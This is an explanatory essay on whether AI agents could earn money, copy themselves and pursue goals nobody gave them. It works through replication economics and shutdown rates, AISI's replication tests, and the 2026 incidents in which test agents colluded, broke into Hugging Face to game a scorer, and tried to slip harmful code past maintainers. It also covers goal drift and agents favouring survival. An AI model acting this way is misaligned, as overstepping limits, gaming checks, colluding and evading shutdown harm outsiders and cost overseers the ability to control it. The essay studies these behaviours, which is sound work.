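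A company can also run many agents a day without running many at once. Abnormal AI's *How we average 77,800 agent investigations a day on one shared harness* describes agents that check emails for the company's customers. If each investigation took a minute, 54 agents working around the clock could do all of them. 01.me's *How Many Digital Employees Can Global Compute Power Support?* (2026) estimates about 6.8 million AI workers worldwide in early 2026, based partly on customer spending on AI services. This is a personal blog's rough calculation, and it assumes that each one works 40 hours a week.

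Money limits all these fleets. At the $1 an hour that Qu and colleagues give for a cheap model, $1 million pays for a million agent-hours, enough to run about 114 agents continuously for a year. That equals the yearly hours of about 556 employees working 1,800 hours each, although an agent may get less or more done in an hour.

Better agents can cost much more. Gaugr, a company blog, reports Anthropic's figures for a group of Claude agents that spent a total of 800 hours on an open problem in AI safety. The computing cost about $18,000, or $22.50 an hour. At that rate, $1 million would run only five agents continuously for a year. The agents may still have been good value, since on Anthropic's measure of progress they closed 97% of the gap between the starting point and the best possible result, while two human researchers closed 23% in about a week. People had chosen the problem and how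 to score it.

Companies fund all of these copies. According to AISI's *Technical primer*, people at AI companies still set research priorities and judge which results to pursue. A company can add a thousand agents in an afternoon and switch them off the next day, so the number it runs isn't evidence that agents can support themselves.

### Why twice as many copies may not do twice as much

A hundred agents can pay a hundred separate invoices in the time one agent needs to pay one. They can't pay a single invoice a hundred times as fast, because somebody has to check the amount before releasing the money. If a fraction p of a job can be split among N copies and the rest has to happen in order, the job goes faster by a factor of

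1 / ((1 − p) + p/N)

If 90% of a job can be divided among copies, ten copies work about five times as fast as one, and a hundred copies about nine times as fast. Adding more copies can never make the work more than ten times as fast.

Copies may also repeat each other's work. When the same email reaches many employees, Abnormal AI investigates it once and reuses the answer. Over two months, its system caught about 1.04 million attempts to start an investigation it had already completed. Without coordination, many of the extra agents would only have added cost.

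Shared mistakes are harder to fix. Suppose three people check an invoice, and each has a 20% chance of missing an error. If their mistakes are independent, all three miss it only 0.8% of the time. Three copies of one model may misread the invoice in the same way, and then the chance stays near 20% however many copies check it. AISI warns in its letter that if AI systems write more code and run more experiments than people can check, companies will have to use other AI systems as checkers, and any mistakes those systems miss could affect the next generation of models.

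### Copies that pay for more copies

An agent without a sponsor has to pay for its own copies out of its profits. Qu and colleagues distinguish this kind of reproduction from simply adding servers, because each new copy can earn money and start further copies. Suppose each copy costs K to start and has s left over each day after paying its running costs. If the copies reinvest everything, the number of copies, N, grows as follows:

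dN/dt = (s/K) × N

The number therefore doubles every K × ln 2 / s days, where ln 2 is about 0.69.

The blog-writing agent has a surplus of about $32 a week. If a new copy cost $100 to start, the population would double every 15 days. The first doubling would take about 22 days because a single agent has to save the whole $100 alone.

After 20 doublings, or about ten months, there would be a million agents. They would have to sell $10.4 billion of blog posts a year for each to keep earning $200 a week. The market for cheap blog posts is surely much smaller than that, so income per agent would fall long before the population reached a million.

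The start-up cost matters as much as the profit. A new copy might need $500 in reserve to survive a run of failures, which would raise K to $600 and the doubling time to 91 days. Reaching a million copies would then take five years, even if demand never ran out.

Small changes in income or costs have a large effect on growth when the profit margin is thin. The figures below start from the blog-writing agent and a start-up cost of $100, then apply hypothetical changes.

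| Case | Weekly income | Weekly running cost | Weekly surplus | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing changes | $200 | $168 | $32 | 15 days |
| Competition cuts income by 10% | $180 | $168 | $12 | 40 days |
| Scarce computing power raises costs by 10% | $200 | $185 | $15 | 32 days |
| A shared mistake costs each copy $10 in refunds | $190 | $168 | $22 | 22 days |
| All three happen | $170 | $185 | −$15 | None, since every copy loses money |

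The copies cause some of this competition themselves, because they all look for the same kind of work. Suppose the surplus falls steadily as the population grows, from s₀ for the first agent to nothing when there are M agents. Then

s = s₀ × (1 − N/M)

If M is 10,000, the first hundred agents can multiply almost as if they had no competition. At 5,000 agents the doubling time has risen from 15 days to 30, and growth stops at 10,000. To get past that limit, the agents would have to find different work.

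Access to computing power can also limit growth. Abnormal AI says that running its models is the bottleneck, and that adding workers can't get around a supplier's limits on how fast it may send requests. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* concludes that most of the world's AI computing power probably doesn't go to the leading developers, so there may be plenty to compete for. But other customers already use it, and an agent that makes $32 a week can't outbid many of them.

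A company can reinvest its agents' profits in the same way. It can also keep expanding at a loss for years if investors will fund it, while a self-funding agent that loses money has to run fewer copies. So companies will probably run far more copies than self-funding agents do, at least at first.

### Staying ahead of shutdowns

A growing population also has to replace the copies that other people shut down. As Qu and colleagues point out, only new copies that actually work count towards this. If money is all that limits copying, and others shut down a fraction d of the population each day, then

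dN/dt = (s/K − d) × N

The population grows only if s/K is greater than d, meaning that the average copy earns back its start-up cost before someone shuts it down. The blog-writing agent needs 22 days to earn back $100. If copies last 40 days on average, the population doubles every 34 days instead of every 15. If competition then cuts each copy's surplus to $12 a week, earning back $100 takes 58 days, and the population shrinks.

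Banks and cloud companies could therefore stop the growth without finding every copy, by shutting copies down sooner or by asking for a deposit that makes new ones more expensive. A deposit would probably work better against agents with small profits than against a criminal's agent that earned $500 a day. At that rate, a copy that costs $100 would pay for itself in about five hours.

The equation assumes that shutdowns happen at a steady rate, but copies that depend on the same company can all be lost at once. Suppose there are 100 copies. If each has a separate 1% chance of being lost in any week, the population loses about one copy a week and can easily replace it. If there is instead a 1% chance each week that their model supplier bans them all, the average loss is the same, but there is a 41% chance that none will be left after a year. Spreading copies across several suppliers lowers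 this risk but makes each new copy harder to set up.

Spore.fun is the closest thing to a real trial of self-funded copying, and none of its first agent's descendants lasted five months.

### AISI's tests of replication

AISI's *RepliBench*, published in April 2025, measures some of the skills an agent would need to copy itself without help. Its 20 sets of tasks cover getting hold of a model's weights, obtaining money and computing power, setting up copies on new computers, and keeping them running. AISI ran the tests in a closed environment and simulated outside services where possible.

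The best of the seven models AISI tested had a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts on 15 of the 20 sets of tasks. This is a generous way to score an agent, because one with only a 7% chance of success on each attempt would still succeed at least once in ten attempts about half the time. On the hardest versions of the tasks, the best model met the same standard on nine sets. Every model failed the test of getting past a simple identity check, though AISI expected later models to do much better.

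AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, showed rapid progress on 11 of the 20 sets. The best model from early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, but by summer 2025 two models had passed 60%. They were best at the early stages, such as obtaining money and computing power, and struggled to set up copies and keep them running. AISI judged that models were "currently unlikely to succeed in real-world conditions", where an agent would have to complete several steps in a row without anyone noticing.

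AISI thinks a model that can't do every component task in these tests probably can't replicate on its own, but it doesn't claim that a model that can do them all would manage the whole process. An agent with an independent 60% chance of completing each of four stages would complete all four only 13% of the time.

The results are also old. AISI had listed no newer replication results on its blog by late October 2026, and developers had released several much stronger models by then. Its 2025 judgement is therefore weak evidence about what the best agents could do a year later.

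## Whether agents pursue goals beyond those they are given

AISI sets the task in its replication tests, so passing them doesn't show that an agent would start earning, saving and copying itself unasked. An agent that could pass all the tests would still have no reason to copy itself unless doing so served its goals. Discussions of what agents would do unasked often conflate three different claims.

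Suppose the small firm's agent has to pay a supplier by Friday, and a new approval rule blocks the payment.

- The agent might go past its limits to finish the task. It finds the owner's password in an old email and approves the payment itself.
- It might keep the goal across sessions. On Monday, with the supplier paid, it is still looking for ways around the approval rule.
- It might have an aim of its own. It moves some of the firm's money into a wallet that only it controls, although no instruction ever called for that.

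An agent that oversteps its task, one that follows a goal stored in its notes, and one with an aim of its own can all look the same from outside. If an owner discovers that her agent has opened a second bank account, she can't tell from that alone which kind she has. She could learn more by cancelling the task and then deleting the agent's notes. An agent that was only overstepping would stop after the first step, one with a stored goal would stop after the second, and one with an aim of its own would continue after both.

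### Why almost any goal could lead to money and survival

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued in 2008 that advanced AI systems of almost any design would tend to protect themselves, gather resources and resist changes to their goals, unless their designers counteracted this. Nick Bostrom gave the idea its usual name, instrumental convergence, in 2012. Money and survival help with almost any goal, so an agent could seek them without enjoying wealth or fearing death.

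Researchers now build tests around the idea. *SchemeArena* (2026) draws on it for the long-term goals in its scenarios, which include self-preservation and acquiring resources. *Human Values Matter* (2026), a study of communities of agents, separates self-preservation from power-seeking, both of which the argument predicts. An agent that earns only enough to stay alive counts as preserving itself, while one that gathers a surplus beyond its short-term needs counts as seeking power. By that definition, a self-funding agent wouldn't be seeking power if it only covered its server bill, but might be if it kept accumulating money.

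How much reason an agent has to protect itself depends on how long its goal takes. If someone shuts it down with probability h each day, and the goal needs T days, the chance that it finishes first is

(1 − h)ᵀ

The table compares a daily risk of 1% with a risk half as large. Both figures are invented.

| Time the goal needs | Chance of finishing at 1% a day | Chance of finishing at 0.5% a day |
|---|---|---|
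| 10 minutes | 99.993% | 99.997% |
| 30 days | 74% | 86% |
| 1 year | 2.6% | 16% |

An agent that makes itself harder to shut down gains practically nothing if its task is to pay one invoice, but becomes about six times as likely to finish if it has a year's work ahead of it. The argument is therefore weak for most of what agents do today, but strong for a standing instruction such as "make money".

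The difficulty of a task also matters, though discussions of instrumental convergence tend to give it less attention. Extra access won't help much if an agent can already pay an invoice 99% of the time. But if the permitted methods can't work, anything else the agent acquires might raise its chance of success above zero, so even a short task can give it a strong reason to seek extra access.

All this describes what would be useful to an agent, but Thorstad's criticism of the power-seeking theorems implies that an agent won't necessarily pursue something because it is useful. Training rewards current models for finishing tasks, and most get no reward for what happens afterwards. *Against Coercion* (2026) accepts that most publicly available language models don't start anything by themselves, because developers built them to answer requests. It adds that this is changing as companies put models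 into systems that run continuously, and that a long-term goal requires an agent to keep track of whether it will continue operating.

Training on tasks could also encourage agents to overstep. If an automatic check decides whether the agent has succeeded, training rewards whatever passes the check, including methods nobody wanted. It would therefore be unsurprising if agents broke rules to pass and showed little interest in what happens to them later.

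### The intrusion into Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test of hacking skill. Each agent had to break into a program through one specified weakness and bring back a piece of data, called a flag, as proof. OpenAI meant to keep the agents apart, but about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages. Roughly 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

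Two METR employees and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI studying what the agents wrote as they worked. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) concludes that the attack seemed mainly intended to find out how the test's automatic scorer worked, rather than to steal the answers.

Many of the agents had tasks that the test's makers had unintentionally made impossible, because nobody could exploit the weakness the agents had to use. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that within four hours the agents had a general way to cheat, which let them work out the flag for any task. But they had read the research paper about the test and believed the scorer would also check how they had obtained the flag, although OpenAI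 hadn't set up that check. They spent days looking for a way to fool the scorer, and they attacked Hugging Face because it looked like a place to find clues.

METR had an AI system label the reasons given by 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. An agent could have several.

| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions to the task, or records of other attempts | 89 |
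| Shared infrastructure or login details | 66 |
| Looking around for anything useful | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the program they had to break into | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

METR didn't have time to check these labels closely, so the exact counts deserve little weight, but the overall pattern is still informative. Two-thirds of the agents showed interest in access that would help with many different tasks. METR also found that agents often had no clear idea how the attack would help them and simply hoped to come across something useful. This is instrumental convergence on a small scale, within a task that people had set. None of the labels concerns money or continuing to run after the test was over.

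The agents generally understood that they were out of bounds. One wrote, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Of the 533 that had been exchanging messages for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90% joined in. A few held back, including one that refused to take part and another that talked a fellow agent out of emailing a dataset's owner because that would mean manipulating a real person. METR searched about 1,300 transcripts and found at most six agents that considered telling a human what was going on, and none that did.

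Some of this behaviour is hard to explain as the pursuit of a task. Agents shared discoveries that didn't improve their own scores. Some volunteered for experiments that would probably end their own runs, so that others could learn from them. This is the opposite of self-preservation, though these agents already thought they had failed and so had little to lose. Nobody had told the agents to help one another. They may have learned to do so in training, but METR's agreement with OpenAI didn't cover how the behaviour arose.

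The case is also better evidence about one unreleased model than about agents in general. OpenAI calls that model the "highly-persistent internal model". Greenblatt estimates that about 5% of the activity came from GPT-5.6 Sol, the other model he names.

### AISI's 122 runs

AISI had a similar incident the same month, in a smaller test. It gave seven models a challenge in a simulated computer network, for 122 runs in total. On 28 July its security staff noticed unusual data leaving the system. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) lists 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, across 10 of the runs.

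| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| The other five models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

In the most serious case, an agent tried to add harmful code to a public software project and deceive its maintainers. A human reviewer rejected the code, and AISI found no evidence of real harm.

AISI attributes all of this to the assignment. The agent searched for ways to solve the challenge until it found routes that involved deceiving people. Schneier on Security's *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges* (2026) calls this "genie behavior". The label fits well because a genie in the stories grants the wisher's own wish, but by means the wisher would never have accepted.

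AISI's choices made the behaviour more likely. It had given the agents internet access, turned off the developers' safety filters against hacking, and never told the agents to leave outsiders alone. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to believe it couldn't succeed without going beyond the test. But in other runs the agent had everything it needed and overstepped anyway, so the mistake can't be the full explanation. AISI can't tell how far the agent understood that it was dealing with real people.

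Mythos 5 overstepped in nine of its runs (21%). Most of the actions were part of one long effort by a single agent, which left behind accounts and instructions that later agents found and used, so the nine runs should not be counted as separate decisions.

Together the two incidents are strong evidence that agents will sometimes go past their limits to complete a task. The agents in Vending-Bench that ignored refunds for the sake of profit did something similar but milder. There is much less evidence about how often this happens in ordinary work. Both incidents came from hacking tests, where the assignment is to break into systems, and many of the tasks were impossible or seemed so. Neither is true of ordinary bookkeeping, for example. But even a very low rate would produce many cases. If the 35 million people who use OpenAI's agents each week gave them one task apiece, and agents went past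 their limits in one task in a million, there would be 35 cases a week.

These incidents are a problem for the view that capability changes little, because Narayanan and Kapoor expect firms to limit an agent's power by limiting its access, and these agents obtained access that nobody had given them. Controls outside the agents still worked in the end, since Hugging Face shut them out and a reviewer rejected the code. The incidents also give the threshold view some support, though the skill that mattered was hacking, which few bookkeepers have. They fit best with the view that people will supply what agents lack. Testers provided the goal and left the agents to work for days without watching closely, and the agents did things the testers hadn't asked for without needing goals of their own.

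### Holding a goal through a long session

An agent that loses track of a goal in an afternoon can't pursue it for months. Researchers call losing track of a goal "goal drift" and have tested agents for it in a simulated investment fund.

Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, told agents to manage a fund either to maximise profit or to minimise carbon emissions. They then sent messages that favoured the competing goal, such as complaints from investors, without telling the agents to change their goal. All four models drifted from the goal they were given. When agents were told only to maximise profit, drift scores ranged from 0.51 to 0.93, where 1 is the worst. Adding that profit was their "one and only goal" sharply reduced the drift.

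A second experiment bears more directly on self-funding agents. The researchers told each agent to make money for a while as a step towards cutting emissions, and then to return to that original goal. They wanted to see whether the agent would start to treat making money as a goal in itself, which they call intrinsification. An agent that earns money to pay for its work could similarly keep earning after the work is finished.

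Agents did drift from the goals they were given, to some extent. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after 16 rounds of making money, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet barely drifted after 64 rounds, when its record was more than 90,000 tokens long. Agents were worse at undoing earlier choices than at making new ones, so they would buy the right stocks but fail to sell the wrong ones.

The researchers looked for the cause of the drift by changing the record the agents saw. When they replaced the money-making rounds with filler of the same length, the agents drifted much less, so the length of the record wasn't the main cause. When they replaced the agents' own earlier replies with meaningless text, drift rose again, apparently because the agents copied the pattern of what came before. Most of the correlations weren't statistically significant, but the drift looks more like copying earlier patterns than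 like a new goal of making money.

These models are now old. Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, repeated the test with newer ones and measured drift in each round as

drift = 0.5 − 0.5 × (A − M) / T

A is the money in stocks that suit the goal, M is the money in stocks that go against it, and T is the total budget. An agent with £70 of a £100 budget in the right stocks and £30 in the wrong ones scores 0.3. If it leaves the £30 unspent instead, it scores 0.15.

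Every newer model showed zero or very nearly zero drift over 30 rounds of pressure. But when the newer models took over from GPT-4o mini after it had drifted, several continued in the wrong direction, even though they could still read the original instruction. Only GPT-5.1 resisted consistently across the experiments. Some of the others correctly identified the goal but still failed to act on it.

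Menon and colleagues also changed the instruction halfway through, from profit to emissions. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept pursuing profit. A version of Sonnet that reasons before answering usually switched, as did the GPT and Gemini models. An owner might find a failure to switch more worrying than drift, because the agent is still following orders she has replaced. The agents that failed to switch were probably influenced by the 15 rounds of their own profit-seeking in their context, rather than resisting a change to their goals as Omohundro's argument predicts.

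Agents that hold to their goals more reliably are more valuable to their owners but may also be harder to redirect. Menon and colleagues point out that forgetfulness currently limits how far an agent can carry a harmful plan.

### Notes that outlast the session

None of these experiments continued after the session ended. To keep a goal for months, an agent needs it in writing somewhere.

How long an agent keeps its goal depends a good deal on where the goal is stored. If agents rewrote their own notes every night, with a 1% chance each time of dropping or garbling the goal, half would have lost it after 69 days, and only about one in 40 would still have it after a year. A fixed instruction that the agent reads whenever it wakes, as OpenClaw's agents can, isn't subject to this repeated risk. But anyone who can edit the file, usually the sponsor, can change the goal.

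Real agents do forget things, as Luna did with the handbook it was supposed to apply to its staff. The inherited drift that Menon and colleagues found suggests that an agent may also pick up a goal from a record another agent left. If the firm replaces its agent with a better model and gives it the old agent's notes, the new agent may pick up the old one's bad habits along with its knowledge of the suppliers.

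The July incidents offer some evidence from outside the laboratory. In the OpenAI case, the agent that set up the main message board passed its research to a second agent with the same task and a larger budget, and the second agent then organised much of the cheating. Other agents saved copies of their notes where a restart wouldn't wipe them. Dozens or hundreds of agents with different tasks joined projects that others had started. In AISI's test, too, later agents picked up what an earlier one had left for them.

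A project can therefore outlast all the agents working on it if they write it down where others will look. Hardly anyone had observed this kind of persistence before 2026. But the testers had given every agent the same general kind of task, so the newcomers already had a use for the plans they found. Activity also declined within days, after many of the runs ended and Hugging Face cut off access. Nobody has shown an agent taking up an abandoned project unrelated to its own instructions.

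There is fairly good evidence that newer models can keep a goal through a long session, but only weak evidence that they keep it afterwards without help. Newer models keep goals better than older ones, which suggests that this improves with general ability and gives the threshold view some support. But a loop like OpenClaw's already gives an agent the help it needs to keep a goal for months, so losing goals between sessions is a barrier only where people choose not to use such a loop.

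### Agents left without a task

The simplest way to look for goals that nobody gave an agent is to leave it without a task and watch what it does. Szeider (2025), in *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?*, ran six models this way, three times each. The agents had a memory that lasted through the run and could send messages to the person in charge. Each run had ten cycles, and each cycle began with the agent reading that it had no external task and could do what it wanted.

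The agents kept busy in three ways:

- In seven runs they set themselves a project and worked on it. One designed an algorithm based on the behaviour of ants, wrote a program to test it, and looked for mistakes in the code, which it had no means of running.
- In four runs they did experiments on themselves. One predicted what it would do first in the next cycle and got it wrong.
- In the other seven they wrote philosophy about their own nature.

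What the agents chose to do depended heavily on the model. GPT-5 and o3 produced projects every time, and Claude Opus 4.1 always turned to philosophy. Szeider thinks the patterns probably reflect what the models learned from human writing. No agent asked for more abilities, tried to extend its run, or complained that the run would end.

That counts only weakly against the idea that models have a hidden wish to survive and grow. The agents had no money, servers or internet access, so they could have done little except ask. The instructions also called the agent "designed for continuous exploration", which suggests a way to spend the time. Even if all 18 runs were independent, finding no cases would be compatible with a true rate of up to about 15%. They weren't fully independent, because Szeider used settings that allow little random variation, so three runs of one model may provide little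 more evidence than one. The models are also a year older than those in the July incidents.

Later studies change the agent's surroundings. *Is this machine playing?* (2026) puts an agent called Eko in an invented world that did not exist when the model was trained, without prompting it to set itself tasks or play. The experimenters test what its activities lead to by giving it goals they had held back and editing its written memory. This resembles the owner's method of taking things away, and should reveal more than reading what an agent writes about itself.

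*OpenLife* (Masumori, 2026) describes agents that have no fixed objective and cites an earlier simulation in which some agents put their own survival ahead of their tasks when resources were scarce, and even attacked competitors. Instrumental convergence predicts this behavior. But the designers of a simulation decide what is scarce and what happens to an agent that runs out, so they may have supplied the motive themselves.

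### Who supplied the motive in "AI Agent Economics"

*AI Agent Economics* (Zhang and Shang, 2026) makes that problem easier to examine because its experiments removed parts of the set-up one at a time. Zhang and Shang built 24 small worlds, each with six identical agents based on GPT or DeepSeek models, and ran each world for up to 25 days. Each agent began with 38 units of energy, lost 3 a day plus a little more each time it used its model, and was eliminated if it reached zero. Agents could earn energy by solving three daily hacking puzzles, worth 14, 22 and 34 units. They could also talk, vote, stand for office and give each other energy, but they had no instructions on how to deal with one another.

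An agent that did nothing would run out of energy on the thirteenth day. In the 12 worlds of the main experiment, the average agent lasted only 11 days, since the six agents together solved about five puzzles per world. They did develop something like an economy, making 86 gifts and loans of energy, 30 of which kept another agent going past its next daily charge. In worlds where an elected agent handed out the puzzles, some candidates promised work in return for votes, and one later admitted that it had broken its promise.

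Zhang and Shang write that these relations arose as the agents tried to keep operating, acquire resources and pursue later opportunities. If nobody supplied those aims, the experiment would be important evidence for the threshold view. However, the standard instructions included a sentence about surviving. When the researchers removed it in four worlds, little changed and agents rescued one another about as often as before, so the wording did not drive their behavior.

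In another four worlds, the researchers still displayed the energy figures but let agents at zero carry on as usual. Transfers fell from 41 in the matching worlds to one, and rescues fell from 12 to none. The agents had been responding to the researchers' rule that running out of energy meant removal. An agent that pays its server bill because the host will otherwise switch it off is in much the same position. It doesn't need to value survival for its own sake, but somebody has to put it in that position.

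One result fits this less neatly. The agents kept competing for the puzzles even when they had nothing left to lose. There were 89 contested elections and 36 promises of work, and five times an agent got a puzzle in exchange for its vote. The agents may have wanted the work itself. But they had little to do in their world beyond puzzles, rewards and elections, and developers train models to complete the tasks in front of them. The number of promises rose only in the worlds that ran on DeepSeek, so that model's training is probably part of the explanation.

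The experiment is therefore good evidence that agents respond to economic pressure without being told to, but it does little to show that they have economic aims of their own. In a separate world with daily charges but no puzzles, agents talked and held elections but never gave each other anything. This was only one world, so it provides limited evidence.

There are stronger hints that training can give an agent aims that no user supplied. Arike and colleagues mention earlier work in which Claude 3 Opus sometimes tried to prevent changes to its values, though no prompt told it to. The agents in the Hugging Face case that gave up their own runs to help others may be another example. In both cases the developer may have unintentionally trained in the tendency, and deleting the task and the notes wouldn't remove it. Neither case involves a wish for money or independence. For now, Drexler and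 others who doubt that such wishes will appear by themselves have the stronger case, but mostly because few people have looked for these wishes in conditions where an agent could act on them.

A more direct test would be fairly cheap. Researchers could give an agent a day-long task, a wallet with more money than the task requires, and a server whose rent is due the following morning, without saying what to do afterwards. An agent with no further aim would finish, report back and let the rental lapse. If it paid for another month, the researchers could delete its notes and see whether it paid again.
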